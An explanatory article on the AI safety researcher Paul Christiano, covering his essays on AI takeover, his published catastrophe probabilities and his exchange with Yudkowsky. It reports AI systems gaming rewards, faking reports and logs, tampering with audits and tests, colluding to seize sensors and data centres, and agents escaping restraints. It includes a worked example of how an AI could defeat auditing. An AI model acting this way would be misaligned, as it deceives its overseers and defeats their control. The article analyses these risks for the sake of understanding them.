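# Paul Christiano on the Probability of AI Catastrophe and Responsible Scaling Policies

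## Who is Paul Christiano, and what danger does he write about?

Paul Christiano is an American computer scientist who works on AI alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers intend, even when it could do otherwise without being caught. He led early research on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training method that helped turn language models into chatbots such as ChatGPT. He is also known for his essays on how AI could lead to catastrophe. In them he gives numerical estimates of the risk, explains where he disagrees with more pessimistic writers, and argues that AI companies should commit in advance to stop under stated conditions.

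The catastrophe Christiano mostly has in mind is an AI takeover, in which AI systems that do not share human values govern the world and people cannot stop them. He told a public audience in Toronto in November 2026 that AI systems would "call the shots" on Earth as humans do now, and that Donald Trump would have no more success stopping them than a private citizen would have stopping the US military (quoted in Wells's *Driverless*, 2026). Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die during or soon after such a transition, but a world where everyone survives and nobody can change course would still count as a takeover.

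### Career and main essays

Christiano studied at the University of California, Berkeley, and finished a doctorate in learning theory in 2017. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, according to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. There he led the research for the 2017 paper *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, according to METR's *Paul Christiano*.

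Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The system acts and receives a numerical reward, and training makes the actions that earned more reward more likely. Nobody can write a formula for rewarding a good backflip or a helpful answer, so Christiano and his co-authors showed people pairs of short clips of an AI's behaviour and asked which was better. They trained a separate model to predict people's choices and used its predictions as the reward. For a chatbot, people compare written answers instead of clips.

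The method rewards whatever looks good to the person judging, which is usually but not always good. OpenAI described an early case in 2017, in which a simulated robot being trained to grasp objects learned to put its hand between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to grasp it. Much of Christiano's writing since then is about what happens when a far more capable system learns the same kind of trick.

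He left OpenAI in 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small nonprofit that does mostly theoretical work. Its ARC Evals team tested whether AI models could do things that might cause large-scale harm. The team later became the independent group METR. Christiano advised METR and sat on its board, but he no longer has a role there.

In 2024 he joined the US government as head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The institute has since become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), where he is a senior technical adviser. He has worked there on testing the most advanced models, including for abilities relevant to national security. Since joining the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026, he has recused himself from all CAISI matters concerning OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

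Several of his essays respond to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher who has argued for two decades that AI smarter than people would, by default, kill everyone. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, one of the first organisations to work on alignment.

Most of the main essays appeared on LessWrong, a discussion site that Yudkowsky started, and on its sister site for researchers, the AI Alignment Forum:

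- *Takeoff speeds* (February 2018), on Christiano's blog *The sideways view*: how quickly AI will transform the world.
- *What failure looks like* (17 March 2019), on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum: two ways in which people could lose control.
- *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (April 2021), on both sites: a fictional history of one such failure.
- *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (June 2022), on both sites: a point-by-point answer to Yudkowsky.
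- *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (January 2023), on both sites: whether his own invention did more harm than good.
- *My views on "doom"* (April 2023), on LessWrong: his probabilities.
- *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (October 2023), on both sites: a defence of published rules for when a developer would stop.
- *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (9 September 2026), on his Substack newsletter.

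He has explained the same views in interviews and lectures. The longest are Daniel Filan's interview with him for the podcast AXRP in December 2021, a three-hour conversation on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023, and three evenings of the AI Safety Foundation's Hinton Lectures in Toronto on 9–11 November 2026.

### Two routes to losing control

Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes AI catastrophe as two processes, one slow and one sudden, that he expected to reinforce each other. He thought the usual picture at the time, in which a single malicious system surprises its makers and quickly overpowers everyone else, was probably wrong.

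The slow process starts from a limit of trial and error, which works only for goals that people can measure soon after acting. A campaigner who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. A friend who wants to help Bob work out whether Alice deserves his vote has no such measure, and has to understand the question. Similarly, reported crime is easier to measure than actual crime, and wealth on paper is easier to measure than real control over resources. Institutions already tend to pursue what they can measure. Machine learning pushes them much further in that direction, because it can search through an enormous number of strategies for raising a measured number.

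Christiano then describes how measures stop tracking what they were meant to measure. Police forces reduce the number of complaints, eventually by suppressing them and hiding their own failures. Investors own shares in ever more profitable companies, but when they try to use the money, their advisers only manipulate them into believing that they have. For a while people notice these problems and fix the measures. In time the fixes become too complicated for human reasoning, so people automate them too and judge the result by another measure. A country that sharply slows this process falls behind economically and militarily.

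There may be no moment at which everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. Christiano concedes that doubters would have a case, since people really would be getting richer for some time, and the purposes the AI systems served might not look much worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials. This concession is unusual for a catastrophe story, and it makes this half of his account hard to refute, because a society sliding into such a catastrophe could look for years like one that was doing well.

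The sudden process concerns systems that seek influence. Training searches through many possible ways of behaving and keeps the ones that score well. A system that pursues influence will score well, like one that pursues the intended goal, because performing well gets an AI deployed and trusted, so developers cannot use the score to tell the two apart.

Christiano said that he did not know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems, and gave reasons on both sides. Influence is useful for many goals, while the intended goal is a narrow target, which suggests that influence-seekers are common among the systems training could produce. But training changes a system in small steps, so it might settle on roughly the right behaviour before the system is clever enough to benefit from scheming. This only partly reassured him, because the system will eventually be clever enough, and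 if its grasp of the goal is still imperfect then, a little more influence-seeking would raise its score just as well as a little more understanding. He concluded that influence-seeking was "very plausible" by default. He thought it possible, though less likely, that it would appear almost every time even if developers made a concerted effort to prevent it. He was reasoning about how search behaves, and no AI in 2019 was capable enough to test this reasoning on.

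Once such systems exist, ordinary testing can make matters worse. If developers give more responsibility to systems that seem honest, seeming honest becomes the best way to gain influence. Monitoring works as long as the monitor is smarter than the system it watches, but people would eventually have to automate the monitors too, and the same pressures would act on them.

Up to this point each influence-seeking system behaves well, because misbehaviour would get it shut down. That changes when society depends on so much automation that it could not recover from many failures at once. Christiano expected the breakdown to start during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few systems go wrong, the disturbance pushes others into situations unlike their training, and the failures spread. He thought it could also happen without visible destruction, with military leaders issuing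 an order and nothing happening.

In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano (2023) used the analogy of a coup to explain why thousands of AI systems built by rival firms might fail together. Joining a coup makes sense only if others join too, so a country can stay calm for years and then turn within days. AI systems that had the same flaw because of similar training would face the same choice at the same time. One that acted alone would meet opposition from all the others, but a war that provided cover, or a few early defections that made success look likely, could lead the rest to join. The easier a joint takeover would be, the fewer early defections it would need. The argument depends heavily on the systems sharing a flaw. If systems from different developers went wrong in different ways, many of them would still have reason to side with people, or at least to stop each other.

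### The AI that is paid for good reports

In the AXRP interview, Christiano defined an aligned AI as one that is trying to do what people want it to do. Filan asked how a misaligned AI could be so much worse than a bad employee is today. Christiano said the comparison was fair except for the numbers. He imagined ten bad employees for every living person, doing nearly all the work that takes thought and running most of the armies. In that scenario, people could not easily take the work back, because they would have nobody else to give it to, and by the time they were sure something was wrong, the systems might be able to stop them.

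Christiano imagines an employee who cares only about performance reviews. Such a worker can be very useful for a long time, because if the reviews are decent, the easiest way to get a good one is to do the job. A made-up example with numbers shows where this goes wrong.

Suppose a company lets an AI run its warehouses and scores the AI's report every Friday from 0 to 10. Honest work earns a 7. A report with faked delivery figures earns a 9. Training strengthens whatever earned more, so the faking spreads until somebody notices. The company then adds an audit a month later, and each fake that the auditors catch costs 20 points. If they catch a share *p* of the fakes, a fake now earns on average

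9(1 − *p*) − 20*p* = 9 − 29*p*

which is less than 7 as soon as *p* is above 2/29, or about 7%. The auditors are better than that, so the faking stops. The managers conclude that they have fixed the problem.

They may have. An AI that has learned never to fake reports would produce this clean record, but so would one that has learned to fake them only when the chance of getting caught is below 7%. As long as the auditors do their work, both send the same reports and earn the same scores. But *p* depends on logs, cameras and the auditors' own software, and a capable enough AI can interfere with all of these. If it can keep *p* at zero, faking earns 9 every week, while honesty earns 7. If it can take over the scoring itself, it can give itself a 10 every Friday from then on, but only if it keeps out anyone who could correct the record.

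Christiano described real-world versions of this cheating in his 2023 talk. An AI can flatter the person who rates it, write code that breaks the tests meant to check that code, or create false logs that hide an error. It can also replace the program engineers use to log in to a server, so that they cannot find out what happened. Takeover is the most extreme form of cheating, and the only one that nobody can penalise afterwards. When people penalise an AI for wrecking a server, it could learn to leave servers alone or to make sure that nobody ever flags the damage. Christiano said it was very unclear which lesson training would produce.

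When an audience member asked why an AI would keep moving on to more dangerous acts, Christiano said he did not expect it to. Every half-measure that people detect and punish is a mistake for the AI, so a capable system would probably try a few, learn that they fail, and stop. It would then either behave well permanently or wait for a chance to do something too big to punish. This makes the theory hard to test, because bad behaviour would fall whether training had worked or had taught the AI to wait. Christiano did think that, if the problem was real, researchers could probably produce fairly compelling demonstrations of it in the laboratory. ARC's current research takes a different approach to the same difficulty. Winer (2026) explains in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* that ARC wants to use a model's internal workings to estimate how often it would fail catastrophically, without having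 to observe any failures.

Filan asked why anyone would rely on longer and stricter reviews if they leave the root of the problem in place. Christiano replied that relying on them would not look foolish at the time, because each extension of the reviews fixes every problem seen so far, and the remaining danger is always of a kind nobody has yet seen. People who warn about that kind of danger have no clear request to make, except to give up something profitable that a competitor will keep doing.

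*Another (outer) alignment failure story* extends this example to a whole civilisation. AI systems run factories, investment funds and defence procurement in ways people can no longer follow, so people judge them by results. In one scandal, a financial adviser puts its client into a Ponzi scheme. In another, a factory colludes with its auditors to report fake revenue. In a war game, drones let a city fall and corrupt the communications so that all seems well. Each time, people respond sensibly, with more sensors, audits of the auditors and penalties that reach further back. The measures work, and for years life improves in every way that people can check. By the end, though, machines have built and maintain the sensors, and no human can tell a real warning from a false one. The systems then seize the sensors and the data centres, fill the records with good news forever, and stop or kill anyone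 who tries to intervene.

Christiano offered this as a story rather than a forecast. In it, alignment is harder, society more competent, and the outcome worse than he expected. He put the story around the 10th to 20th percentile on each count. He also thought it improbable that every machine's goals would turn out as a natural extension of what its training rewarded, as the story assumes. The story is meant to show that disaster does not require careless people or an AI that picked up some alien goal by accident.

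Readers questioned the story's ending, and one asked why no security AI would expose the plot to collect a large reward. Christiano agreed that one would if it could make the danger clear to people, since developers would train some systems to do that. The story therefore requires a plot whose harm people cannot see even when an AI points it out, such as one that relies on machinery no human understands. It is plausible only if such plots exist and arrive before AI has helped to solve alignment. Christiano thought it more likely that people would have enough time to find a way to avoid this outcome, with AI doing much of the research.

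### The danger as he put it in 2026

Christiano restated the mechanism in September 2026 in his statement on joining the board. He wrote that AI companies now train their agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, to get as much reward as they can. He said it had long seemed possible in theory that this would lead agents to undermine human control, seek power and resources, and cover their tracks, in pursuit of goals that merely correlate with reward. He added that public evidence from recent incidents suggested this was "not just a theoretical possibility".

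He did not say which incidents he meant. According to Ammon News' *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026), AI agents had by then broken out of their restraints and got into outside computer systems without OpenAI's researchers knowing. Two months later, his first Toronto lecture covered one such case, the OpenAI hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Gibbs, *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*, 2026). Incidents like these are good evidence for the early steps of his argument, because they show that agents get past limits people set and that the people in charge do not always notice. They are weaker evidence for the last step, since an agent can break a rule to finish a task without any tendency to keep control afterwards. Christiano says the evidence "suggests" something, and it doesn't support a much stronger claim.

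Christiano's explanation of why an AI would turn on its makers has hardly changed since 2019. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, remarks that, apart from the timing, Christiano could have described nearly the same world in 2016. But this overlooks a change in where he expects the catastrophe to happen. In 2019, and still in the 2023 talk, he thought the most likely catastrophe would come after AI had spread through the whole economy, with years of scandals and repairs on the way. By November 2026 his most urgent worry, as he told Patel (2026) in *Paul Christiano*, was that AI would automate AI research itself, and that developers would lose control of the resulting systems within a year or so. His 2019 essay had allowed for this, saying that if progress was fast enough, the same problems would arise inside an AI lab rather than across the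 world. A lab moving that quickly may not have many smaller accidents for people to learn from first.

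## What probabilities of catastrophe has he published?

Since at least 2019, Christiano has given estimates of the risk ranging from 4% to about 50%. They vary mostly because they differ in what counts as a catastrophe, how many years they cover, and what he assumes AI developers will do in the meantime. He gave his fullest set of estimates in April 2023, in a short LessWrong post called *My views on "doom"*.

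### The numbers in *My views on "doom"*

Five days before the post, the technology podcast Bankless released an interview with him, *How to Solve AI Alignment with Paul Christiano* (2023). According to Bove (2023), in *OpenAI’s former top safety researcher says there’s a ‘10 to 20% chance’*, he said in the interview that there was maybe a 50-50 chance of doom shortly after AI reached human level, and maybe a 10 to 20% chance of an AI takeover with many or most people dead. Either number could be taken as his "p(doom)", the usual shorthand for a person's probability that AI ends in catastrophe. He wrote the post largely because people had misread these numbers.

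In the post he separated dying from having a bad future, since most people might survive a takeover. He also separated an AI takeover from other harms that powerful AI could bring, such as a more destructive war during the rapid change that follows its arrival. His estimates, which the forum post *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* turns into charts, were these:

| Outcome | How it comes about | Probability |
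|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | AI systems that humans build take over | 15% |
| | Those systems do not take over, but they build smarter AI, and a takeover follows later | 7% |
| | Total | 22% |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | Because of an AI takeover | 11% |
| | For other reasons, such as war or terrorism, because of AI or soon after it | 9% |
| | Total | 20% |
| Humanity irreversibly ruins its future within ten years of powerful AI | AI takeover | 22% |
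| | Extinction without a takeover | 9% |
| | Some other way, such as a permanent dystopia, unwise commitments or people driving themselves crazy | 15% |
| | Total | 46% |

By "powerful AI" he meant AI that makes human labour obsolete, and by "most humans" more than half. The parts add up to the totals, but the totals overlap. Rearranging them gives five outcomes that exclude one another and sum to 100%:

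- AI takes over and most people die: 11%.
- AI takes over and most people survive: 11%.
- AI does not take over, but most people die anyway: 9%.
- Most people survive without a takeover, but the future is ruined in some other way: 15%.
- None of these happens: 54%.

Christiano's probability of "doom" therefore depends on what the word means. It is 11% for a takeover that kills most people, 20% for most people dying in any way, 22% for any takeover, and 46% for any ruined future. One reader of the post, who put the chance of a ruined future at 80–90%, had previously thought Christiano's figure was closer to 20% than to 50%.

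The rearrangement slightly simplifies his views. A commenter pointed out that the 11% covers only ten years while the 22% has no time limit, so a takeover might kill most people in somewhat more than half of cases. Christiano replied that almost all of his takeover risk fell within ten years. He also admitted that he had treated "most humans die" and "humans go extinct" as nearly the same when he included the 9% in the third total.

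The remaining 54% includes bad futures as well as good ones. A commenter on *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* gave the example of an immortal dictator who uses AI to hold all political power for a thousand years and then loses it. That would be terrible, but people could still recover, so it doesn't count as a ruined future.

Christiano warned readers to treat the percentages as having "0.5 significant figures". He was probably half joking, but the phrase can be read literally. One significant figure allows nine values from 10% to 90%, and by the same arithmetic half a significant figure allows about three, such as 10%, 20% and 50%. On that scale, 22% is the same as 20%, and 46% means about half. He also said he might give 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after, usually without having learned anything new. Only the 15% for AI systems built by humans had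 much to do with his job, and he did not recommend that anyone defer even to that estimate.

All of these estimates assume that people will try to prevent disaster. In the comments, Christiano guessed that if nobody made any effort to avoid a takeover, the 15% would become about 50%, and that if the neglect went on indefinitely, an eventual takeover would be perhaps 80–90% likely. He was not sure that "no effort" had a definite meaning, since a firm that wants to sell a working product already has some reason to fix a misbehaving one. A similar assumption about effort explains much of what he said in 2026.

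### Why the 2019 figure looks so much lower

Christiano's best-known early estimate is 10%; he gave 46% four years later. The 10% comes from an August 2019 interview with AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, published as *Conversation with Paul Christiano*. He said that alignment was "like 10% doominess". When asked what that meant, he explained that the future was 10% worse, in expectation, because of our failure to align AI. A one-in-ten chance of losing everything would count as 10% on this measure, and so would a one-in-five chance of losing half. The figure is therefore not a probability of death or takeover. He said that he had made it up, that it was below 50%, and that it would be higher if AI came soon.

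The 2019 figure also covers only cases in which developers try to build an AI that does what they want and get one that is not even trying to. If a well-behaved AI later built a dangerous successor, he regarded that as the AI's failure and left it out. In 2023 he listed that possibility separately, at 7%. The 2019 figure is therefore more comparable to the 15% for takeover by AI that humans build than to the 46%.

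He arrived at something like 10% by counting what he called saving throws, a term from role-playing games for a dice roll that can still avert a disaster. There might be no serious problem. If there was one, developers might cope with it just by trying, or researchers might solve it on paper in advance. People might also refuse to build systems that would destroy everything they value, and an unaligned AI, if built, might not be as bad as feared.

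He attached rough numbers to two of these. He thought it about two to one that a non-trivial problem existed, and gave researchers at least a one-in-three chance of solving it completely on paper. Suppose that two further saving throws work half the time each, and that all four are independent. The chance that every one of them fails is then

2/3 × 2/3 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/9

or about 11%. The two halves are invented for illustration, and Christiano pointed out that the throws are not really independent. An incompetent society is more likely to fail at all of them. But partial successes can also add up, so that a problem that is a little easier than feared and a little better understood becomes one that people manage to solve.

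He had a more general reason to start with a low estimate. Few problems can reduce the future's value by a tenth, because a hundred separate problems of that size would leave only about one part in 38,000 (0.9 multiplied by itself a hundred times). A claim that a problem is that bad needs a strong argument, and in 2019 he did not think the arguments for much higher estimates were strong enough.

In December 2021 he told Filan that failure to align AI made the future 10% or 20% worse in expectation. This estimate already allowed for the chance that alignment works. He thought the loss would be close to 100% if alignment failed completely, so an average loss of 10–20% implies roughly a 10–20% chance of complete failure. Christiano's estimate of the risk from alignment failure, the problem he worked on, therefore went from about 10% in 2019 to 10–20% in 2021 and 15% in 2023, which is hardly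 a change for such rough numbers. The 46% looked like a large increase because he was answering a much broader question.

### The figures from 2026

When he joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026, Christiano estimated the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years. He called this an "all-things-considered" estimate and repeated that he had no model that could produce precise or stable numbers.

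In Toronto two months later, Christiano opened his first lecture by saying there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. If development continued as rapidly as possible, he said, the chance was "something like a coin flip". Wells reports that Christiano hoped the risk would be lower because governments might slow development, but called it "exceptionally high" even in that case. A few days later he told Patel that the risk of a takeover over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly above 10% if developers went full speed ahead without taking precautions that would slow them down. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that Christiano was speaking as a private citizen, not for the board.

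| Date | Question | Condition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2019 | Expected loss of the future's value from failed alignment | None | About 10% |
| December 2021 | The same | None | 10–20% |
| April 2023, podcast | Doom shortly after human-level AI | None stated | About 50% |
| April 2023, podcast | AI takeover with many or most people dead | None stated | 10–20% |
| April 2023, post | AI takeover | None | 22% |
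| April 2023, post | Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | None | 20% |
| April 2023, post | Ruined future within ten years of powerful AI | None | 46% |
| September 2026 | Irreversible loss of control within one year | None | 4% |
| September 2026 | Irreversible loss of control within three years | None | 15% |
| November 2026, lecture | AI takeover within three years | Development as fast as possible | About 50% |
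| November 2026, podcast | AI takeover within one year | None | Nearer 10% than 1% |
| November 2026, podcast | AI takeover within one year | Full speed without precautions | Significantly over 10% |

### Do the 2026 figures fit together?

A 15% risk and a coin flip over the same three years can both be right, because only the coin flip assumes the fastest possible development. How likely would he have to think that is? Call its probability *q*, and call the three-year risk in all other cases *r*. If his overall estimate is still 15%, then

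0.5*q* + *r*(1 − *q*) = 0.15, so *q* = (0.15 − *r*)/(0.5 − *r*)

If the risk in the other cases, *r*, were zero, *q* would be 30%. But he called the risk exceptionally high even with restraints on development, so *r* must be at least a few per cent. At *r* = 5%, *q* is 22%, and at *r* = 10%, it is 12.5%. The September and November figures are therefore consistent only if he gave development at the fastest possible pace no more than about a one-in-five chance.

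That is surprisingly low for someone who had just written that the industry was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Mowshowitz thinks a significant slowdown is unlikely. However, the condition in the lecture was demanding. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*, quotes Christiano as describing a world that builds AI "as quickly as we can, in the easiest way we can". Companies that race but still hold a model back for testing, or spend part of their computing power on safety, do not quite meet that condition. Splitting the future into full speed and everything else is also crude. Christiano could, for example, give a 10% chance to a reckless race with a 50% risk, a 40% chance to an ordinary race with a 15% risk, and a 50% chance to a real slowdown with an 8% risk, which again totals 15%.

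The one-year figures are harder to reconcile, because neither the 4% nor the "more like 10%" carries a condition. In November, Christiano said only that his estimate was closer to 10% than to 1%, which headlines reported as "about 10%". An estimate of 4% is closer to 1% by subtraction but closer to 10% by ratio, since 10% is 2.5 times 4% and 4% is four times 1%. People who work with very rough probabilities often think in ratios, so he might have given Patel the same answer in September.

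Even if he had moved all the way from 4% to 10%, the change would be smaller than the one he described in 2023, when he said he might go from 33% to 66% from one day to the next. Going from 33% to 66% multiplies the odds by four, while going from 4% to 10% (from odds of 1 to 24 to odds of 1 to 9) multiplies them by about 2.7.

There is still reason to think he became more worried during the autumn. He told Patel that the speed of progress had been on his mind "especially over the last few weeks". Constantin reports that he pointed to hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month, most of which came after the September statement. In Toronto he described the past three to six months as extremely alarming, but part of that period came before he wrote down 4%.

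If the first-year risk did rise to 10%, his old three-year figure is out of date. In September he put 4 percentage points of risk in the first year and 11 in the following two. If the risk in the later years stayed the same, the three-year total would rise from 15% to about 20%. If it grew in the same proportion as the first-year risk, the total would be nearly 38%. With a 5% risk at slower speeds, the chance of full speed could be as high as a third in the first case and 72% in the second. He gave no overall three-year number in November, so it is unclear which case is closer to his view.

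His estimate of "significantly more" than 10% for one year at full speed is reasonably consistent with his other statements. He put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about a third if nobody slowed down, and according to Patel, he thinks no single current approach to alignment has better than even odds of keeping such a system under control. If people lost control of it half the time, and soon after it was built, the one-year risk would be about 17%.

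Another remark from the lecture implies a higher probability. Gibbs quotes him as telling the audience that, for most people in the room, the most likely cause of death was "an AI accident". Cancer causes roughly a quarter of deaths in Canada, so for this to be true, a listener's lifetime chance of dying because of AI would have to be at least about that high. A 50% chance of takeover, with most people dying in half of takeovers as in his 2023 figures, gives 25%. His September estimate gives only 7.5% over three years, so the rest of the risk would have to come in later decades. The remark fits his picture of a race much better than his all-things-considered view.

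So the 50% reflects a changed condition. The move from 4% towards 10% is probably a modest change of mind that his imprecision makes hard to see. His views changed more between 2023 and 2026, mostly about timing. In 2023 he gave extremely powerful AI only a 15% chance of arriving by 2030. If a takeover followed in 22% of those cases, the risk before 2030 was around 3%. By September 2026 he put the risk by September 2029 at 15%, about five times as high. He has not published a new figure for the risk over the whole future, so he may expect the danger sooner without thinking it much larger in total.

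### Are such numbers worth stating?

One commenter on the 2023 post answered with his own estimates and reserved 33% for outcomes that fit none of his categories. He called this Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished measurable risk from unmeasurable uncertainty. Within the remaining 67%, he gave misuse of AI a 10% chance of being existentially bad. If it wasn't, he thought people were 60% likely to solve alignment before AI was able to take over. His totals were 24% for takeover, 31% for doom of any kind and 36% for things going fine.

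Excluding the 33% he held back, his figure for doom would be 31/67, or 46%, the same as Christiano's, though he put more weight on takeover and less on other disasters. He thought the resemblance mostly showed how uninformative such numbers are.

Christiano partly agreed. He said the numbers added little to a basic position, which is that takeover is a real possibility and not an exotic one, and that the world will probably be changing very fast by the time powerful AI exists. He also said the world is fairly robust against extinction but not against takeover. The commenter agreed with all of this, though the two had published different probabilities of takeover.

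Other people who take the danger seriously give much lower probabilities. By early 2023 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson had said 2% and the philosopher William MacAskill 3%, though people who compare such figures often mix up different definitions of doom. A later essay put the chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone at 2.6%, about an eighth of Christiano's 22% for takeover. Its author called himself a rosy optimist by the standards of people who have looked into the subject. Even with this lower estimate, he thought his readers were much more likely to die this way than in a car accident, and he still urged many of them to work on alignment.

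In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere (2023) argues against high estimates in general, such as an 80% chance of doom by 2070. He argues that people discover and spread arguments for danger more readily than arguments against it, that the community worried about AI reasons badly in some ways, and that long chains of reasoning with imperfect concepts deserve less confidence than they get. He accepts that the risk matters but objects to treating catastrophe as all but assured. His criticisms weaken an estimate of 80% much more than one of 22%, because doubt about a long argument is a reason to be less certain, and it is unclear whether someone who is already unsure should raise or lower their estimate in response. His criticism that arguments for danger spread more readily applies to Christiano as much as to anyone, since Christiano has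 spent his career among people who look for ways that AI could go wrong.

In a forum post, the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel suggests that people worry most about the risks that are hardest to analyse. He thinks it is reasonable, on first hearing of a strange new danger, to give it something like a 10% chance of being existentially bad. That estimate can stay near 10% for years if the danger remains obscure, whereas a better understanding would soon lower it. If so, a figure near 10% may reflect how little anyone knows more than any evidence about AI. Christiano's 2019 estimate fits this description closely, since he called it a made-up number and gave his own lack of knowledge as one of his main reasons for it.

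Garfinkel's suggestion can be tested, because someone at 10% who expects to learn the truth should see a 90% chance of learning that there was no danger. In the 2019 interview with AI Impacts, Christiano described evidence that would change his mind, including an AI that behaved nicely to win people's trust and later betrayed them despite modest efforts to prevent it, and systems that exploited things their overseers did not know. Seven years later he judged that real incidents had taken the concern beyond theory, and his estimates for the near future rose. That counts against the idea that his 10% was only a placeholder for ignorance. The test is weak, though, because he chose the signs himself and also decided whether he had seen them.

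The AI researcher Richard Ngo is more concerned with how such estimates sound to people who distrust them. In *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms*, he advises people to make claims about their own models where possible, such as saying that they see few plausible ways to survive. He says anyone who gives a percentage should add that it depends on how much room they leave for the unknown. "More like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" follows the spirit of this advice better than 22% does, because it would still be true if Christiano had doubled or halved his allowance for surprises.

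Press reports do not always preserve Christiano's careful wording. Wilkins opens his article by saying that the odds of averting a takeover "over the next year or so" may be no better than a coin toss, but Christiano had been talking about three years and the fastest possible development.

Rough figures are good enough for setting priorities. In 2019 Christiano guessed that about a thousand people working full-time on alignment for twenty years might cut the risk from 10% to 5%. One person's share would then be a thousandth of five percentage points, or 1 in 20,000 of the value of the future. He called that a good deal, and it would still be one if the 10% were 3%. But his estimates are too rough for the difference between his 20% and his 22% to mean much, or for use in a calculation whose conclusion a factor-of-two error would overturn.

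Numbers also help people find out what they disagree about. One commenter on the 2023 post thought catastrophe was at least 95% likely if governments and companies failed to respond effectively. Christiano's most comparable estimate was 50%, for a world that made no effort to avoid a takeover. The questions differ slightly, but the gap was wide enough to show that the two disagreed about how hard the technical problem was, not only about how well governments would respond. Christiano said someone confident that the problem was real and hard to fix could reasonably double his takeover estimates.

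Waiting to see what happens will settle very little. If September 2029 comes without a loss of control, which Christiano gave an 85% chance, the evidence will favour someone who gave loss of control no chance over him by a factor of only 1/0.85, or about 1.18. That should barely move anyone who was undecided. If control is lost, there may be nobody able to evaluate his forecast. People can check his forecasts of the steps that are supposed to come first, such as his one-in-three chance of superintelligence by November 2027 if nobody slows down.

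## Where does he agree with Eliezer Yudkowsky?

*AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky, June 2022) lists 43 points on why artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do, is on course to kill everyone. Yudkowsky did not think alignment was impossible. He wrote that people could probably build a safe superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future. But he argued that without one, they must succeed on their first attempt with an AI strong enough to kill everyone, because a mistake would leave nobody to try again. They can experiment freely only on weaker systems. He thought waiting would not solve this, because he expected several other developers to reach the same capability within about two years of the leader. He concluded that the leader would have to use its AI for a "pivotal act", one drastic step that stops everyone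 else from building a dangerous AI. His example was burning all the world's GPUs, the chips used to train AI, which he called a mild overestimate of what was necessary.

Much of the list explains why current training methods would not produce an AI that people could trust with such a task. Developers can train a system only in situations where its mistakes do not kill them, and must then hope its good behaviour carries over to situations where mistakes would. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, yet humans invented contraception, so heavy training towards one goal need not produce a mind that wants it. Nobody can read a model's thoughts well enough to check what it wants. In the last part, Yudkowsky says the alignment field is making no real progress and has no plan. He set a low standard for success, and would accept a sufficiently powerful AI with a less than 50% chance of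 killing more than a billion people.

Christiano replied the same month with *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), which lists 19 agreements and 27 disagreements. He agrees with much of what Yudkowsky says about the world's situation and some of what he says about the technology.

### Losing control to AI

Christiano agrees that powerful AI systems have "a good chance" of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity. He considers this much more likely than people destroying themselves with physical technologies. His 2023 estimates support that comparison only if any loss of control to AI counts, even when most people survive. For outcomes in which most people die, he gave AI takeover and other causes nearly equal probabilities.

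He also thinks there is a good chance that a takeover would look like an abrupt coup, with little opportunity to resist. In his experience, people who hear this replace it with a duller story that fits what they already believe, such as that AI will be harmless until somebody gives it weapons. Christiano accepts that killer robots could speed up a coup, but he estimated that it would come less than a year sooner in a world full of AI-controlled robots than in one where AI only does research. He saw very little chance that people would keep meaningful control of their future if extremely powerful unaligned systems were running on a server farm somewhere.

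The essay does not explain how a system without an army would win, but he gave part of an answer in his Toronto lectures. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that he said an AI could recruit human allies and play people with conflicting goals off against each other. If a government tried to shut the AI down, the AI could create so much confusion that an ordinary person could not tell whether the AI, the government or a tech company was to blame.

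In Yudkowsky's best-known example, which is much stranger, an AI emails DNA sequences to a laboratory, persuades somebody to mix the resulting proteins, and ends up with microscopic machines that kill everyone at the same moment. Christiano's version needs no new science, so finding the microscopic machines far-fetched is no reason to dismiss it.

### Danger without consensus

Christiano agreed that catastrophically risky systems could plausibly exist soon. In the comments, though, he guessed that the chance of a singularity, the point at which AI makes the world change too fast for people to follow, was only 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040. He also expected no strong consensus about the danger until AI posed a meaningful existential risk every year. He thought there might never be a "fire alarm", an event that makes it obvious to everyone that everyone else has seen the danger too.

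His first reason was that when people think about AI accidents, they turn to risks that sound more realistic and less like science fiction, which are much less likely to be existential. His second was that there is strong social and political pressure to talk instead about how AI shifts power between groups of people. In an earlier version of the essay, he called Yudkowsky's name for this pressure, "the last derail", hyperbolic but on point. Christiano later said that citing the term might well have been unwise, but that pressure to change the subject was central to his experience of working on alignment.

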